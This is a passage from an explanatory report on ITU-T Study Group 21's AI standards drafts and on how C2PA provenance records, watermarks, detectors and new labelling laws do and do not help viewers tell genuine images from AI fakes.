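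Question 5's work on the speed of language model services is also fairly concrete. It covers how much text a service produces per second and how long a user waits for the first piece of an answer, both of which are easy to measure and matter to customers. Question 5's standard for models that handle several kinds of media uses older measures, including word error rate for speech and BLEU, which compares a machine translation with human ones. Both have exact formulas, but a high BLEU score is weak evidence that an open-ended answer is true or helpful.

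The compression standard F.748.53 may be among the more technical of Question 5's AI texts, since it covers a format for packaging models. It is also the text that most clearly repeats SC 29's work. The criticisms of duplication and technical thinness are therefore somewhat at odds, because a precise format is more likely than a vague framework to conflict with another body's standard.

### Are the framework documents only a first step?

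Question 5 sent 12 drafts forward for approval in July 2026, counting both approval routes. Ten have "requirements" or "framework" in their titles, and the other two are a functional architecture and a set of assessment criteria. Defenders of these documents can say that engineers should agree on what a system must do before they specify how it does it. Judging by the titles, though, none of the 12 is a protocol or a file format.

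Some of the work is moving beyond requirements. One of the 12 drafts sets requirements for software libraries that let AI processors from different makers exchange data during large computations. At the same meeting, Question 5 opened an item on the programming interface for those libraries, which defines the commands programmers use and what each one does. That item could produce a specification that two companies can implement separately and still connect their products. Question 22, the SG21 team for content protection, also finished a set of requirements in July and began the technical specification.

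Question 7's work on electrical substations has moved more slowly in this direction. Its requirements and framework are now going through approval, and the team has begun a "functional architecture". That document may show the parts a system needs without specifying how a camera from one maker should communicate with software from another.

Other drafts are dropped before they get that far. In July 2026 Question 5 dropped five, which covered knowledge sharing between AI computing platforms, resource management in AI clouds, generated text, optical character recognition (software that reads printed or handwritten text) and a framework for training large language models on many processors at once. ITU gives no reasons. The drafts may have been weak or out of date, or may have had too few people to write them. Five is a meaningful number to drop, given that Question 5 updated 22 other drafts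 at the meeting, but it also opened ten new ones.

Question 5 has also released an AI tool that checks drafts against ITU-T's editorial rules and grades the problems it finds as critical, major or minor. The tool should make documents tidier, but correctly formatted requirements can still be too vague to test.

### Does SC 42 do any better?

SC 42 would fail much of the same test. Its catalogue includes concepts and terminology, guidance on risk management, an overview of ethical concerns and guidelines for AI applications. Two engineers could not build compatible systems from these documents, and SC 42 does not intend the documents for that purpose. A committee that covers all of AI will naturally write a lot of general guidance.

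SC 42 has a stronger answer on auditing. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor can check whether the organisation has them and refuse a certificate if it does not. In 2022 SC 42 also agreed to ballot its members on rules for the bodies that carry out these audits. But the certificate covers the organisation and its procedures, so a company could hold one and still sell a model that gives poor answers.

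SC 42's work on robustness is more technical than this, and its general documents at least give other committees a shared vocabulary. Generality is harder to justify in Question 5's work, because it deals with particular applications. A standard for checking a surveillance camera or a medical image should be able to specify what input to use, what to measure and what result is good enough.

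## Can authenticity standards stop people who mean to deceive?

Authenticity standards mostly can't stop people who mean to deceive, because those people can ignore any standard, however well written. This applies to C2PA's specification as much as to anything SG21 might produce. Honest publishers can still use such a standard to prove where their pictures came from.

### From camera to viewer

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA's format. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Any change to that data produces a different hash. The camera puts the hash into a provenance record, adds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key.

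A certificate links the key to whoever holds it, such as the camera's maker. Specialised authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Websites prove their identity to browsers in much the same way. An independent timestamp service can also confirm that the record existed at a given moment, which helps keep it valid after the certificate expires.

Back at the newspaper, an editor crops the picture, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that follows the specification checks the camera's record and stores it inside a new one, together with the result of the check. It then records the crop, computes a new hash and signs the new record. C2PA (2025) calls the earlier version a "parent ingredient". A viewer can trace the picture back to the camera as long as every program that handled it followed these steps.

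The newspaper then uploads the picture to a social network. If the platform keeps the record, a viewer can open the picture in a checking tool, which recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer's authority on the trust list. The tool should also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate (cancelled it early), but C2PA makes this optional.

If every check passes, the viewer knows whose key signed the file and that the protected data has not changed since, but not that the flood happened. The photographer may have staged the scene, or the newspaper may have put a false caption on a picture of last year's flood. C2PA acknowledges that its credentials are not a judgement on whether the information in them is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, adds that trust in the content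 depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is embedded in the picture itself, by software that alters the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A decoder can read it later, often even after someone has edited the picture. The watermark may hold only an identification number for a fuller record stored elsewhere. An AI image generator can add the watermark as it creates the image, but software has to add one to a photograph afterwards.

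Detectors look for statistical traces that AI generators leave in images and estimate how likely it is that an image is synthetic, so the image doesn't need to carry a mark. Young and colleagues think the best private detectors could be about 95 per cent accurate on images from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool them.

Accuracy can fall sharply outside those conditions. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on re-digitised images, such as those made by photographing a screen. DRCT scored 89.6 per cent overall but 64.3 per cent on the re-digitised images. Several other detectors scored below 40 per cent on them.

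### The deceiver adds no mark

The easiest way to avoid a marking standard is to use a tool that doesn't apply it. Anyone can run an open-source image generator on their own computer, and Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from such models will carry no mark.

Viewers could respond by distrusting every image without a record. Whether that makes sense depends on how many genuine images have one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 50 are fake and none of the fakes has a record.

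| Share of genuine images with a record | Genuine images without one | Fakes without one | Chance that an unmarked image is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 50 | 50/905, about 5.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 50/145, about 34% |

If 5 per cent of all images are fake and few genuine ones carry a record, an image without a record is only slightly more likely to be fake than the average image. If 90 per cent of genuine images carry one, a missing record is a real warning, but about two in three images without one are still genuine.

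Some of those 95 genuine images will come from people with old phones, and others from people with good reason to hide their identity. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it. The more viewers expect a C2PA record, the more they will doubt her footage if she leaves it out.

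A detector could help with unmarked images, but it would also put many honest people under suspicion. If 50 of 1,000 images were fake and the detector were right 95 per cent of the time on both fake and genuine images, it would catch about 48 fakes and wrongly flag about 48 genuine images, so half of the images it flagged would be genuine. That is accurate enough to help a newsroom decide which pictures to examine first, but not to justify accusing someone of deception.

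### The mark disappears

A provenance record is easy to lose, often by accident. C2PA states that its design does not protect against the complete removal of a record. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file strip the record.

Platforms also often fail to label AI content as promised. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit.

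Indicator's audit measured whether viewers saw a label, not whether the platform kept the record. Some of the failures also began before the upload. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding C2PA records to the output of its own AI tool. But nobody in Indicator's tests was trying to hide anything, so even honest content was poorly labelled.

Such losses can undo the benefit of wide adoption. Suppose 90 per cent of the genuine images in the example start with a record, but platforms remove it from two thirds of them. Only 285 of the 950 genuine images would still have a record when they reached viewers. The chance that an unmarked image was fake would drop from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, close to what it was when hardly anyone used the standard.

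Watermarks survive more than attached records do, but a determined person can still remove many of them. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 kinds of attack, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. It set the detection threshold so that about one in 10,000 unmarked images would be wrongly flagged as watermarked. Many recent methods survived moderate compression and blurring, but none survived every attack.

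Watermarks that a generator builds into an image generally did better against the strongest attacks than those added later. This helps with labelling AI images, but it helps less with the newspaper's flood picture, which can only have a watermark added later.

Young and colleagues recommend using a signed record and a watermark together. If a platform strips the record, a checking tool can use the number in the watermark to find a stored copy. This would recover many records lost by accident and should make casual removal harder. They still expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to defeat every method they studied.

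### A trusted key signs something false

A false picture with a valid signature may be worse than an unsigned one, because the viewer has been told to trust the signature. Nikon had this problem within weeks of adding C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025.

A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the C2PA system on Nikon's Z6 III camera, and Nikon confirmed it on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature.

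Horshack's pictures still passed in the available verification tools because the tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When someone forced that check, the pictures correctly failed. Nikon could revoke its certificates, but it couldn't change other companies' software.

The problem lasted well beyond the first few weeks. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. It reports that months later, Adobe's tool accepted the signature on Horshack's AI image, while another approved tool rejected it. Neither tool reported the revocation.

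Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults. Someone could replace the trusted timestamp on a picture, or change the location recorded by a Google phone, without approved tools detecting it. A signed file from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed one a year later, although nobody had changed it. They blame both the specification and the programme that certifies products, which relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

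These faults matter most while few people use the standard. Suppose that 5 of the 50 fakes in the example carry a valid signature. If 10 per cent of genuine images are also signed, 5 of the 100 signed images are fake. That is the same rate as in the whole set, so a signature doesn't help a viewer judge whether an image is genuine. If 90 per cent of genuine images are signed, 5 of the 860 signed images are fake, or about 0.6 per cent. A signature is then useful evidence that an image is genuine, but viewers would also be more likely to believe the five signed fakes.

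C2PA can fix some of these problems. In January 2026, it adopted a few of the suggested changes in version 2.3 of its specification. Golaszewski and colleagues also credit Google with using some in its Pixel 10 Pro phone. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Software fixes cannot stop someone who holds a secure key from using it to lie.

### What honest publishers gain

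Supporters of these standards can fairly reply that catching liars was never the main purpose. C2PA itself says its credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation. A signed record lets an honest publisher show that a picture is its own and that nobody has altered it, whether or not liars cooperate.

News organisations and governments have begun to use records in this way. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for newsrooms that issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its cameras. In October, the British government said it was trying out C2PA's records on some of its own content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). If someone circulates a doctored version of a ministry's video, the ministry can point to the signed original.

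This is a good answer to the charge that the standards are useless, but promoters have sometimes claimed more. Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works for the US National Security Agency, say that publicity for C2PA has overstated what it can do, and advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. A year earlier, the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (2025) encouraged organisations to start adopting the same technology. The two positions are compatible if organisations treat the early years as a trial, which is roughly what the British government is doing.

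### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to label them clearly.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of AI systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

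On 10 June, the European Commission published the final text of a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out practical steps for meeting the duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission said companies could use the Code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had approved it as adequate.

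The law should increase the share of AI content that carries a mark, since the large providers have a lot to lose by breaking it. According to Masnick, Anthropic has already begun to watermark text because of it. The law will do much less about someone who runs a model at home that doesn't mark its output and who doesn't intend to label the result. And a mark that software can detect is of little use to viewers if the platform doesn't show it.

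Young and colleagues explain that California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones sold in the state must offer buyers the option of adding such data. The Act also calls for marks on AI content to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which Young and colleagues consider beyond current technology.

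China bans people from removing AI labels, South Korea requires providers to tell users when realistic output comes from AI, and in 2025 India proposed a label covering a tenth of the image. The AMAS forum has published a policy paper on these legal approaches. Sala, who chairs the forum, writes in *Building trust in AI-generated media* that the paper gives a clearer picture of where the approaches are starting to converge. Sala also says that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone, and wants laws on deepfakes to include media literacy.

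### What difference could ITU make?

If the work moved to another committee, people who mean to deceive would still not sign their fakes, and a signature would still not prove that a scene was real. Critics who raise these limits against SG21 in particular are blaming it for problems that C2PA and ISO cannot fix either.

ITU could do more about lost provenance records. Keeping them intact takes cooperation from phone makers, platforms and regulators in many countries, and nearly all governments already belong to ITU. A regulator in a small country is more likely to hear about a provenance standard at an ITU meeting than to join an industry coalition. If it then asked platforms to preserve the records, its citizens would benefit from work that camera makers have already done.

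A common visible label would also suit ITU. Young and colleagues want regulators to support one standard mark that people everywhere can understand. A person who sees one symbol in Seoul and another in Paris may not realise that they mean the same thing. Agreeing on a symbol takes slow diplomacy, but the symbol would not need updating every time someone found a new flaw in the software.

ITU-T could also publish test files for tools that check authenticity, as it does for video decoders. One file might carry a revoked certificate, and any tool that accepted it would fail the test. C2PA could do this sooner, and probably should, but a public test from ITU would give governments a specific requirement to put in purchasing contracts.

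Delay would be a serious problem if SG21 tried to write the technical format itself. Its meeting in July 2026 was only its third since it took over in January 2025, whereas C2PA released two versions of its specification in the first four months of 2026. If ITU-T had copied version 2.2 into a Recommendation, it could have preserved faults that C2PA has since corrected. SG21's finished paper on authentication workflows sets no requirements, so it avoids this danger but cannot make anyone check for revoked certificates.

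Distrust could do more harm than delay. If governments decided through ITU which certificate authorities belong on a trust list, a state that controls its own press could try to influence whose signatures are trusted abroad. This danger is hypothetical, and SG21's chair has no power over C2PA's list, but some Western newsrooms might still be wary of a system developed under a chair from Huawei.

C2PA has a similar problem with governments that distrust American technology companies. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all take part in it, and these governments may not want them to have so much influence over which pictures look trustworthy. ITU might be able to bring such governments in, provided it refers to C2PA's existing format and leaves the choice of trusted signers to a body that no single government or company controls.
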